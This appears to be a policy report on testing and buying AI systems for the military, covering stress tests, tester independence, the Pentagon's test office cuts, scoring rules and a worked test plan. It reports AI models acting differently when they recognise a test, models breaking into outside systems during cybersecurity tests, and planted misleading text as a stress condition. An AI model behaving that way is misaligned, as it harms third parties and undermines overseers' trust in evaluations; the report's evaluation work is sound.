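Any list of conditions leaves out whatever its writers failed to imagine, so adversarial testers should also have time to explore. They might hang a net over a truck, send a drone a false position, give an assistant contradictory orders or unplug a cable halfway through a task. When something odd happens, they can investigate it immediately instead of having to move on to the next run in a fixed plan.

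The testers look for failures deliberately, so the number they find is not a failure rate. They should add each failure to the list as a new condition, record it in enough detail to reproduce it, repeat it several times, and try similar settings to see how far the problem extends. If they find nothing, the buyer still needs to know how well they searched. One way to check is to plant a few known faults in a copy of the system and see how many the testers catch.

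Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an exercise full of invented names and tidy files, a model might follow a rule more carefully than it would in a real office, or it might take more risks because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

Testers can make the exercise more realistic by using uncleaned copies of real documents and by mixing test tasks into ordinary work. They can also give the model the same task in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, then compare the results. The model may still notice that it is being tested, so the buyer should keep comparing test results with records from actual use.

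### Choosing conditions fairly

Vendors can reasonably object that any system will fail if the buyer picks strange enough conditions. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, used the strongest available level of each distortion. A buyer whose cameras never produce such coarse pictures has no reason to reject a detector for failing on them. A badly chosen stress test could also reward a vendor that happened to prepare for it.

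The buyer can avoid most of this by basing every condition on expected use and publishing the range before vendors start work. For the truck-finding drone, the range might include visibility down to 200 metres, temperatures between −20 and 40°C, and one jammer of a stated power within five kilometres. The weather limits can come from records for the places where soldiers will fly the drone, and the jammer's power from reports of what an enemy uses. After the vendors submit their systems, the buyer draws the settings for each test at random from this range, so vendors know the range in advance but not the exact settings. A vendor that makes its drone work across the whole range to pass the tests has done what the buyer wanted.

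It also helps to have experienced operators attempt the same task with the same video. If they can't see the truck through the fog, the detector shouldn't be marked down for missing it, though it should still report that the view is unclear. The buyer should publish results for each condition as well as the average, because a unit in Norway and one in Kuwait need the same drone to work in different conditions.

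Adversarial testers should be free to go outside the published range of conditions, because an enemy won't keep to it. But marking a vendor down for failing in conditions it wasn't told about would be unfair. The buyer can instead ask the vendor to fix the faults that matter, warn users about them until they are fixed, and add the new conditions to the published range for the next round.

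## Choosing who tests and what they may see

Someone has to choose the stress conditions, run the tests and decide what counts as a failure. A buyer can give this work to the vendor, the programme office, an independent government office or an outside evaluator such as a non-profit laboratory. These testers differ in what they can see and in what they gain if the system passes.

| Tester | What it can usually see | What it stands to gain |
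|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole system, including training data and failed runs, but often little of how soldiers will use it | Payment if the system passes |
| Programme office | Whatever the contract entitles it to, plus users' complaints | A programme that keeps its funding and its schedule |
| Independent government office | Real users, military test ranges and secret information about enemy weapons | A reputation for finding faults, and nothing from a pass |
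| Outside evaluator | Whatever the vendor or buyer agrees to show it | A reputation for expertise, and further access or work |

The vendor knows the most about the system but has the strongest reason to stop looking once the results are good. Even a vendor that is searching for faults can overlook them. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts the company already held. Staff noticed the gap only when they were gathering material in August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts revealed a fourth incident. A further search of about 481 million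 transcripts found nothing else as serious.

A programme office can act on a fault the same day, but its managers need the programme to stay on schedule. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, defended its independent test office, DOT&E. He argued that someone independent has to confirm "that you tested right", because programme managers and builders may not (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

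### What vendors write about their own tests

The easiest check is to ask vendors to describe their own testing. More than 300 public bodies in the United States use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored how much each form disclosed on a three-point scale, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

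Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. But 21 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None reported a result on a public dataset, and 22 forms got the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor answered the performance question by claiming a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. A buyer would also want to know how many of the reports contained mistakes.

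These scores measure disclosure, so some vendors may have had good test results they kept private. In the interviews, vendors worried that rivals would read sensitive details. They also treated the forms as advertising, because the coalition keeps a public register of them. The coalition mainly checks the forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

One agency official did get frank answers from a vendor, and thought this was because the vendor "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation, then running tests. A vendor that could lose its funding next month will probably feel less safe, so a buyer on a short cycle should expect less candour and rely more on tests.

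### The Pentagon's test office since May 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, and its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The military services run the operational tests. DOT&E approves their test plans for major programmes and checks whether the results support the conclusions.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law doesn't require. He argued that the office duplicated other offices' work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, thought the office valuable but "burdensome", and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown.

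The projected saving is large, but it would take more than four years to match what the Army spent on headsets that it bought despite known faults and never issued. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of Congress asked who had produced the $300 million estimate and how (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each unit.

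| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Ten of the 15 restored posts went to the space and cyber units. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* draws on the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The difference may be partly because the table has no row for the unit that handled policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished.

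The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, for example, which includes the jamming that defeated drones in Alaska. GAO's figures support the complaint about workload, as they work out to about three programmes for each authorised post before the order, almost six just after it and just under four by January. If the office started with 126 posts, the increase was even larger. Hegseth also stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's test data, disrupting access to it for about two months.

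The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts didn't cause all of this fall. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. An office that has just lost most of its staff may decide that more readily. In August, members of Congress asked Hegseth what part the cuts had played.

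Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) counts a drop from 251 to 152 programmes on the public oversight list. Ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the total had not changed by more than 23 in any of the previous three years. Some of the programmes removed had not been cancelled. For example, the article reports that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle.

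DOT&E gives much less attention to programmes on the five-year rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Action officers, who have an interest in their office's survival, told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Military Times notes that GAO identified this as a risk and did not confirm any case of troops receiving a system with an undetected fault, but a smaller test office is less likely to find such a case. GAO asked whether the law should require oversight of these programmes. Until it does, a buyer on this route can't assume that DOT&E will examine the system.

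The office's findings have also become harder to access. According to the letter to Hegseth, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Those reports contain many of the public findings on the F-35 and the headset. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

### What fuller access adds

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this claim for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic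 had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Seeing the internal version didn't change the reviewers' overall verdict, but it changed their reasons for it. Those reasons matter for judging the next release, because good monitoring might keep a more capable model safe, while limited ability no longer protects against harm once that ability improves. The reviewers still saw only the report and not the records behind it, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

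METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

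Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone with only the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. A buyer has the same problem when a vendor says its system meets a limit but doesn't give the measurement.

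Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still can't check the reasoning. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that under terms announced in October, the company can't veto METR's publications, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data.

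Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR openly acknowledges the ties. After Gyges wrote, it contradicted Anthropic on important points, which suggests that the ties did not silence it, but Anthropic can still withdraw its access. A buyer is in a stronger position than METR because it can stop paying a vendor that denies testers access.

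Government testers can also investigate commercial models and publish what they find. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise and reported in August that the model had gone beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as it normally did at the time. Independent testers therefore also need rules for containing their tests.

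### Bringing testers in early

Programmes begin with plans that optimistically assume the system will do well in its tests, and the schedule slips when it doesn't. Programme managers often blame these delays on the problems that testers discover. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". The faults exist before the tests, and skipping the tests would leave soldiers to discover them later.

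The complaint is partly right about testing at the end, when repairs are expensive. GAO accepts that late testing helps soldiers understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed up delivery. It recommends that testers help write the acquisition strategy, test repeatedly as the design develops, and share data between developmental and operational teams. The final operational test can then be shorter because it builds on earlier results.

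Suppose a tester at the first planning meeting for a drone, in January, asks how the drone will record the moment it loses its radio link. An engineer might need one day to add that feature. If no one asks until June, the vendor may have to install more memory and repeat several weeks of flights.

The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases already include some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the rapid route mostly don't. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth complained that the department had acted on none of them by August 2026. GAO did not measure how many weeks these practices save, so the case for early testing is strong in principle, but its benefit is hard to quantify.

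### What the contract should grant

The buyer should settle access before signing, while vendors are still competing for the work. Testers need:

- Logs of every run, including those that the vendor abandoned or considers invalid.
- The vendor's list of known faults, with the cause of each and the date of the repair, so that they can track reliability growth.
- Repeated access to the exact version that users will receive, on days that the testers choose.
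- The model's weights, or at least the probabilities of its answers, if the buyer wants an estimate of failures too rare to count.
- Copies of all test data on a computer system that the buyer controls, so that the end of one contract doesn't cut testers off from their own evidence.
- The right to report to the official who decides on payment without the approval of the vendor or the programme manager, and to publish a version for other buyers.

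Vendors have good reasons to protect trade secrets and to keep unrepaired security holes out of public reports. The contract can list the few kinds of information a vendor may remove from the published report and let testers state whether the removals affect their conclusions. It can also delay publication of a security hole until the vendor has fixed it. These restrictions should not apply to what the official paying for the tests sees. In return, the testers should agree not to work for the vendor's rivals. The vendor should not see held-out test items, or logs that would reveal them, until the testers have retired those items.

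### Staying independent at monthly speed

Testers who meet a vendor's engineers every week learn a lot about the system, but they may come to share the engineers' view of it. Some will have suggested features that they later have to judge. The buyer can avoid this by having one group work with the vendor while another, which had no part in the design, assesses the release the buyer may order. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. In procurement, they also should not depend on the programme manager for their budget, and their contract should last long enough that they can't lose their work in April because of an unfavourable report in March.

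Monthly testing also needs enough people. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. Repeating that effort every month would take about six people. This estimate is rough, since METR was studying a company's research rather than testing a product, and a team that stays with one system doesn't have to relearn it each month.

Testers can save time by focusing on what has changed. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report, dated three weeks apart, and added an appendix on how its two reviews differed. A system tester could likewise list the vendor's changes and repeat only the tests those changes might affect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks repeatable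 tests and expertise matter alongside access. A test that a second team can repeat also lets the buyer replace its testers and still compare releases.

Suppose a full evaluation takes six weeks and a new release arrives every four. A single team testing every release will fall two weeks further behind each time, while two teams working on alternate releases will have eight weeks to test each one. If the buyer can afford only one team, that team should fully test every second release and run a short set of repeat tests on the others. The buyer should place large orders only for releases that have had the full evaluation.

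## Setting scores, thresholds and payments

The buyer has to use the test results to choose a vendor and decide how much to pay. Vendors will work towards whatever rule the buyer announces, so the rule affects the next release as well as the current award. Government buyers have decades of experience with secret test data and warranties, but the case for thresholds, delayed payment and random scoring rests mostly on theory.

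### Weights or a threshold

Suppose vendor A scores 95 in the demonstration and 40 under stress conditions, while vendor B scores 85 and 75. The winner depends on how the buyer combines the two scores.

| Rule | Vendor A | Vendor B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 80% demonstration and 20% stress | 84 | 83 | A |
| Average, 70% demonstration and 30% stress | 78.5 | 82 | B |
| Product, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 as powers | 79.9 | 82.9 | B |
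| Stress score of at least 60, then best demonstration | Out | 85 | B |

With weights of 80 and 20, one more point in the demonstration is worth as much as four more points under stress. B wins if the stress weight exceeds 22%, so a buyer who picks 20% because it is a round number unintentionally chooses A. An average makes sense when a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another, as a drone's longer range might compensate for a slower launch. Multiplying the scores penalizes very low results more heavily, though a vendor can still offset them.

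A threshold is better for a requirement that strengths elsewhere can't make up for, such as telling friendly vehicles from hostile ones. But it mainly motivates vendors just below it, and gives vendors no reason to improve once they pass. B could move engineers from jamming to the demonstration until its stress score fell to the low 60s and still qualify. A vendor at 20 might abandon stress work if it can't reach 60 in time.

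Luck also decides some results near the 60% threshold. If the stress test has 100 independent runs, a system with a true success rate of 55% has an 18% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 65% has a 12% chance of failing. With 400 runs, both chances fall below 3%. Monthly retries make false passes much more likely. A 55% system that takes a new 100-run test every month for six months has a 70% chance of passing at least once, even if it never improves.

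Vendors who know this will aim above the threshold. To pass a 100-run test 95% of the time, a system needs a true rate of about 67%, compared with 64% for a 400-run test. A more precise test therefore lets vendors aim closer to the threshold, which does no harm if the buyer has set it at the level users need.

The buyer can combine the two approaches by setting a threshold for each essential condition and giving credit for stress results above it. If a result falls within about two standard errors of the threshold (10 points for 100 runs), the buyer should do more runs under rules fixed in advance before deciding. Payments can also rise gradually to avoid a sudden cut-off like the one in the first round of the drone trials.

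Ranking vendors becomes less informative as their scores get closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between the leading model and the tenth on Chatbot Arena fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. When two vendors' scores differ by less than the test's margin of error, the buyer should treat them as tied and choose between them on price or delivery.

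Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Scores that were low partly through bad luck would tend to rise anyway, but the researchers' checks suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. This finding is a reason to publish stress results separately for each condition, so that vendors and their customers can see the weak ones. It doesn't prove that the leaderboard caused the improvement, because developers also hear about weaknesses from users.

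### Weighting many test items

A real test has dozens or thousands of items, and most benchmarks average the scores on them. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) worked out how a benchmark's designer should weight the items if an AI lab will respond to the weights. They adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks.

1. The designer announces a weight for each item.
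2. The lab divides its effort among activities such as training on more text or on worked examples. One activity can improve several items, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.
3. The results depend partly on luck, and the lab dislikes risk.
4. The designer picks the weights that give society the most value after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of the risk.

For a single item, the best weight is v = w × x/(x + rs). Here w is the item's value to society (its "welfare" in the paper), and x is its improvability, or how far the lab can raise the result for a given cost; s is the variance due to luck, and r is the lab's dislike of risk. For many items, the best weights are v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where M describes how effort on one item also improves others, and Σ contains the variances and covariances.

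The following invented figures apply the simple rule to a truck detector, with r at 1 and no links between items.

| Item | Value (w) | Improvability (x) | Variance (s) | Weight (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks at night | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Trucks in fog | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Moving trucks | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Faster map display | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |

The map display is the easiest item to improve, but it gets the lowest weight because users hardly need it. Moving trucks get less weight than trucks at night because luck affects the result more. If that luck comes from having too few runs, doing four times as many would cut s to 1 and raise the weight for moving trucks to 8.

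The lower weight for fog is harder to accept, since soldiers may need the detector most in fog. The rule assumes that the values of different items add up. If a detector that fails in fog is useless, that assumption is false, and a threshold for fog is safer. The rule is also meant for steering future work, so a buyer choosing between finished systems can weight items by their value alone.

A rule that picks well among existing offers can lead to worse offers later. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated two sellers of subscriptions and an AI model that chose between them. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time with verified total prices. But once the sellers could adjust their prices and descriptions to the buyer, the lowest benefit to the consumer was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with verified prices. This result is fragile,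 because the range of differences found by resampling the scenarios included zero.

Haupt and colleagues applied their three measures to OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. To measure welfare, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. An AI model then matched test questions to kinds of work. Only 6% of the weighted matches for automation were to work where people wanted both automation and help. For every mathematics question in the comparison, at least one general-knowledge question did better on the two welfare scores.

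To measure how easily performance on each question could be improved, the researchers compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training. Training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions. For about 14%, the cheapest way was pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and improvement on these questions cost a median of 29 times as much as on the first group. A plain average score would therefore encourage a lab to work on the first group and neglect the second. After allowing for difficulty, questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, also had about three times as much random variation as those from MMLU.

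These results depend heavily on whose welfare counts, and workers' wishes leave out customers, students and safety. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a final set of weights, and no lab has worked under the rule, so a buyer should use it as a checklist for each item, not as a formula. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI companies and their customers, also supports starting with value. Scores in the simulation outpaced customers' satisfaction when the benchmark's weights differed from customers' needs and companies learned that optimizing for the benchmark raised scores faster.

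Averaging also makes a test easier to cheat on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It assumes that this training would produce a perfect score on each of those parts and change nothing else.

| Way of combining the parts | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
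|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beating each rival on at least half of the parts | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on one part of the test, so a large gain in points may raise its rank only slightly. This makes cheating harder, but it also treats a one-point win like a 50-point win. Adding a third vendor can also reverse the order of the other two. Partly for that reason, HELM, a set of language-model tests, replaced win rates with average scores in 2025. A buyer comparing three vendors would lose too much information by using win rates alone, but could use them to check whether the winner's lead comes from a few items.

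### Holding back part of the payment

The buyer can also make part of the payment depend on what happens after the demonstration. If the buyer pays everything after one month, the invented vendor with 10 engineer-weeks spends only 0.25% of its effort on robustness. Suppose the buyer instead pays 60% after one month, when a hidden weakness has had a 5% chance of showing, and 40% after twelve months, when the chance is 46%. Average visibility, weighted by payment, rises to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.21. The vendor then spends 4.4% of its effort on robustness, and the system's true value rises from 33.2 to 37.5.

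That is about half of the gain from making the vendor wait a year for the full payment, which would raise the value to 41.9. A surprise trial before the first payment, with a 40% chance of exposing the weakness, would raise it to 41.5 without any delay. Combining the trial with the split payment gives 42.7. For a buyer who can use only one of the two, the trial is the better choice, at least under these assumptions.

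Delayed payment is hardest on small companies. On a $1 million contract, a start-up that borrows at 15% would pay about $55,000 in interest while it waits eleven months for the last $400,000. A large company borrowing at 6% would pay $22,000. The start-up may raise its price to cover the difference or decide not to bid. If it doubts that it will still exist in a year, the later payment will also have less influence on it. The buyer could release half of the held-back money after six months, which would cut the start-up's interest to $40,000 and lower the system's true value only from 37.5 to 36.6. Paying interest on the balance would also help.

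The contract must define what the later payment depends on. By the twelfth month, the vendor may have replaced the software eleven times, and some failures will be the fault of a battery supplier or an untrained operator. The buyer needs a log that ties every failure to a software version, and someone other than the vendor or the paying office to settle disputes about the cause. There is no direct field evidence on how delayed payment affects the robustness of AI systems. The closest experiment, the lemonade-stand game, measured exploration rather than robustness.

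### Warranties and rewards for reporting faults

A warranty makes the vendor responsible for faults after delivery, so in theory it works like a delayed payment. Congress required warranties on major weapon systems, but GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) estimated that the military was spending about $271 million a year on them and getting back about five cents for every dollar.

Programme officials told GAO that warranties did not motivate contractors to improve quality. The five cents alone would not show this, because a warranty that persuaded a company to build a better radar would also produce few claims. The warranties were also bound to be expensive, because a weapons maker with one customer charges that customer the whole expected cost of repairs, while a carmaker can spread the risk over millions of customers. GAO recommended repealing the requirement and letting programme managers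 buy a warranty where it made sense.

Poor administration was part of the problem. GAO's 1987 report *DOD Warranties* found that officials had analysed whether the warranty was worth its price in only nine of 97 contracts. GAO's 1989 audit of 48 contracts, also titled *DOD Warranties*, found that the military services had not fully set up systems to manage warranties. A unit that doesn't record a failure can't claim for it. Withholding payment puts the buyer in a stronger position than a warranty does, because the vendor has to show that it has earned the money, but both depend on records of failures.

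Rewarding vendors for reporting their own faults could bring out what their engineers already know. Suppose admitting a fault costs a vendor $50,000 in repairs and lost goodwill. If the vendor stays silent, there is a 21% chance that the fault will come out before the last payment and cost it $150,000, an expected loss of $31,500. A reward of more than $18,500 would make reporting the better choice. If a surprise trial raised the chance of discovery to 43%, the expected loss would be $64,500, and the vendor would have reason to report the fault even without a reward.

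Vendors who are paid to report faults may leave easy ones in place to report later, or divide one fault into several. The buyer can limit this by paying according to severity, capping the total, and paying only once for each underlying cause. Reported faults should not lower the vendor's score in that round unless they take the system below a safety threshold. These rules are based on reasoning about incentives, so a buyer should try them on a small contract first.

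### Published, secret and random tests

Vendors' choices also depend on what they know about the test in advance.

| Design | What vendors can prepare for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | The exact items | Vendors tune their systems to those items |
| Secret test | Whatever they guess will be in it | Vendors may prepare for the wrong conditions and dispute the result |
| Random draw from a published range | The whole range | A lucky draw can favour one vendor |

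Organizations outside AI have long gamed published scoring rules. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes American law schools that cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and created make-work jobs for graduates to improve their employment figures. The paper also cites evidence that public report cards led American hospitals to avoid sicker patients.

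Face recognition provides the best long-running example of secret test data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has tested commercial software since 2002. Developers send in their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST called unseen images the "gold standard" because they reduce the opportunities to cheat.

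NIST keeps the test images secret but tells developers what kinds to expect. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka list the types of image, such as mugshots and visa photographs, and give the range of face sizes for some of them. Programs may not learn from the test images. If a program tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Before the real test, NIST runs each program on a few sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's machine, so a faulty installation doesn't count against the developer. Developers may submit once every four months.

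Accuracy has improved greatly. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that the program tested in 1993 wrongly rejected 79 out of 100 genuine matches when set to accept one impostor in 1,000. The figure was 54 in 1997 and averaged 20 in NIST's first test in 2002. Nobody can say how much of the gain came from testing, because the Pentagon's research agency ran the earlier tests, the images differed, and cameras and computers were improving anyway. A research director at IDEMIA, a leading vendor, gave the tests part of the credit. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was still advertising its first-place results.

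Even when the test images were secret, programs developed weaknesses that the main score didn't reveal. In 2019 NIST examined nearly 200 programs and found that the accuracy of most of them varied widely between demographic groups. It could check this because it had the programs and more than 18 million images that it could split by group. A buyer who keeps every submitted version and labels the test data by condition can likewise look for a weakness that nobody thought of when the programs were tested.

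NIST's *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)* describes a secret fingerprint set that includes nobody from the related public database. Evaluators of a truck detector would do the equivalent by keeping whole locations secret, because two photographs of the same truck on the same road are almost the same test item. NIST's approach is harder to copy for commercial models that run only on their developers' servers.

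A buyer who picks test settings at random from a published range should draw several. A vendor whose drone can handle only half of the range has a 50% chance of passing one draw but about a 3% chance of passing five independent ones. All vendors should face the same settings, and the buyer should reserve some draws for the hardest part of the range so that an easy set can't come up by chance.

The buyer could also randomise the weights, for example by announcing that a coin toss will decide whether demonstration and stress are weighted 80/20 or 20/80. Vendor A would then score 84 or 51, and vendor B 83 or 77. A vendor that dislikes risk will prefer results like B's. Ederer and colleagues show that random weights like these can beat any published linear scheme if the buyer needs both tasks done well and the vendor knows better than the buyer which task is cheaper, strongly dislikes risk and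 has only a mild preference between the tasks.

They also show that published weights are better when the vendor has no such private knowledge or isn't cautious enough for uncertainty to make it balance its work. A large company with fifty contracts may hardly care about one coin toss, while a start-up that depends on the award will care a great deal and charge for the risk. Fixed weights of 50/50 would have put B ahead by 80 to 67.5. The case for random weights is entirely theoretical, so a buyer should randomise the test conditions first.

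### Fairness to bidders

Bidders can challenge an award if the buyer didn't follow the rules it announced. In ordinary competitive purchases, US law requires agencies to tell bidders the significant evaluation factors and their relative importance. Secret test items easily comply with this rule, as does a random draw if the buyer publishes the range and the method. Secret or random weights would be much harder to defend, because bidders wouldn't know how much each factor counts. GAO, which rules on many bidders' complaints, generally doesn't review awards made through other transactions, but losing bidders may still go to court or to Congress.

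Consulting vendors early can prevent some disputes. NIST invited public comment on the draft plan for a 2024 test of face recognition in video, according to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*. It then ran the test in two phases and sent each developer a report card in between. But consultation also lets vendors argue for whatever suits their own products. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the incentive to influence a benchmark's design grows with the stakes. The buyer should therefore publish the comments it receives and explain any changes it makes in response.

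The buyer can protect a random draw from suspicion by having an independent office make it before vendors submit their systems and keep the settings sealed. After the test, the buyer should release the settings and give each vendor its own results. It should also write down in advance how it will handle ties and results near a threshold. GAO can take up to 100 days to decide a complaint, which is longer than three monthly cycles, so a complaint about an unclear rule in January could still be delaying an award in April.

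## A worked test plan for six months of monthly demonstrations

Suppose an army wants an AI agent to triage maintenance reports. When a mechanic writes that a truck pulls to the left under braking, the agent decides how urgent the repair is, sends the report to a workshop and reserves the parts. Three vendors compete from January to June, with a demonstration every month and a selection at the end. The programme is fictional, and every number in its plan is illustrative.

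Each vendor gets 600 test runs, and in each run the agent handles one report from start to finish. Running the agent is cheap, but an experienced mechanic needs about 10 minutes to judge each result, so judging all 1,800 runs from the three vendors takes about 300 hours.

Testers count two kinds of mistake. In an ordinary error, the agent chooses the wrong workshop or part, which wastes someone's morning. In a serious failure, it marks a dangerous fault as non-urgent, loses a report, or changes a record it had no reason to touch. The army can accept serious failures on up to 2% of reports because supervisors review the agent's work every evening.

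### Dividing the 600 runs

| Use | Runs per vendor (illustrative) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Visible demonstrations | 240 | 40 a month |
| Rechecks of earlier functions | 60 | 12 a month from February |
| Frozen release under stress | 300 | June, with 60 runs in each of five conditions |

In each demonstration, 30 runs test a task the buyer has announced, using ordinary reports. The other ten use a stress condition the testers draw that morning. For the rechecks, testers choose four older tasks and run each three times. Three runs will expose a task that the new release has broken completely, but a task that now fails half the time would still pass all three 12.5% of the time.

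The frozen release is the version that the vendor may not change during the final test. Its five stress conditions come from interviews with mechanics and a security team:

- handwritten or badly scanned reports
- slang, abbreviations and misspellings
- missing or contradictory details
- a parts database that is slow, out of date or offline
- text planted to mislead the agent, such as an instruction to treat every brake fault as minor.

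The buyer publishes this list in January but keeps the test reports secret. Half of the runs go to the frozen release because only those runs test the version that the army would use. If the buyer used 500 runs for demonstrations and rechecks and 100 for the frozen release, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% even if the final test had no failures, which is above the army's limit.

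### What the final 300 runs support

The same 95% confidence bounds that apply to any demonstration give these limits.

| Serious failures | Highest rate not ruled out, all 300 runs | Highest rate not ruled out, one condition with 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 10.1% |

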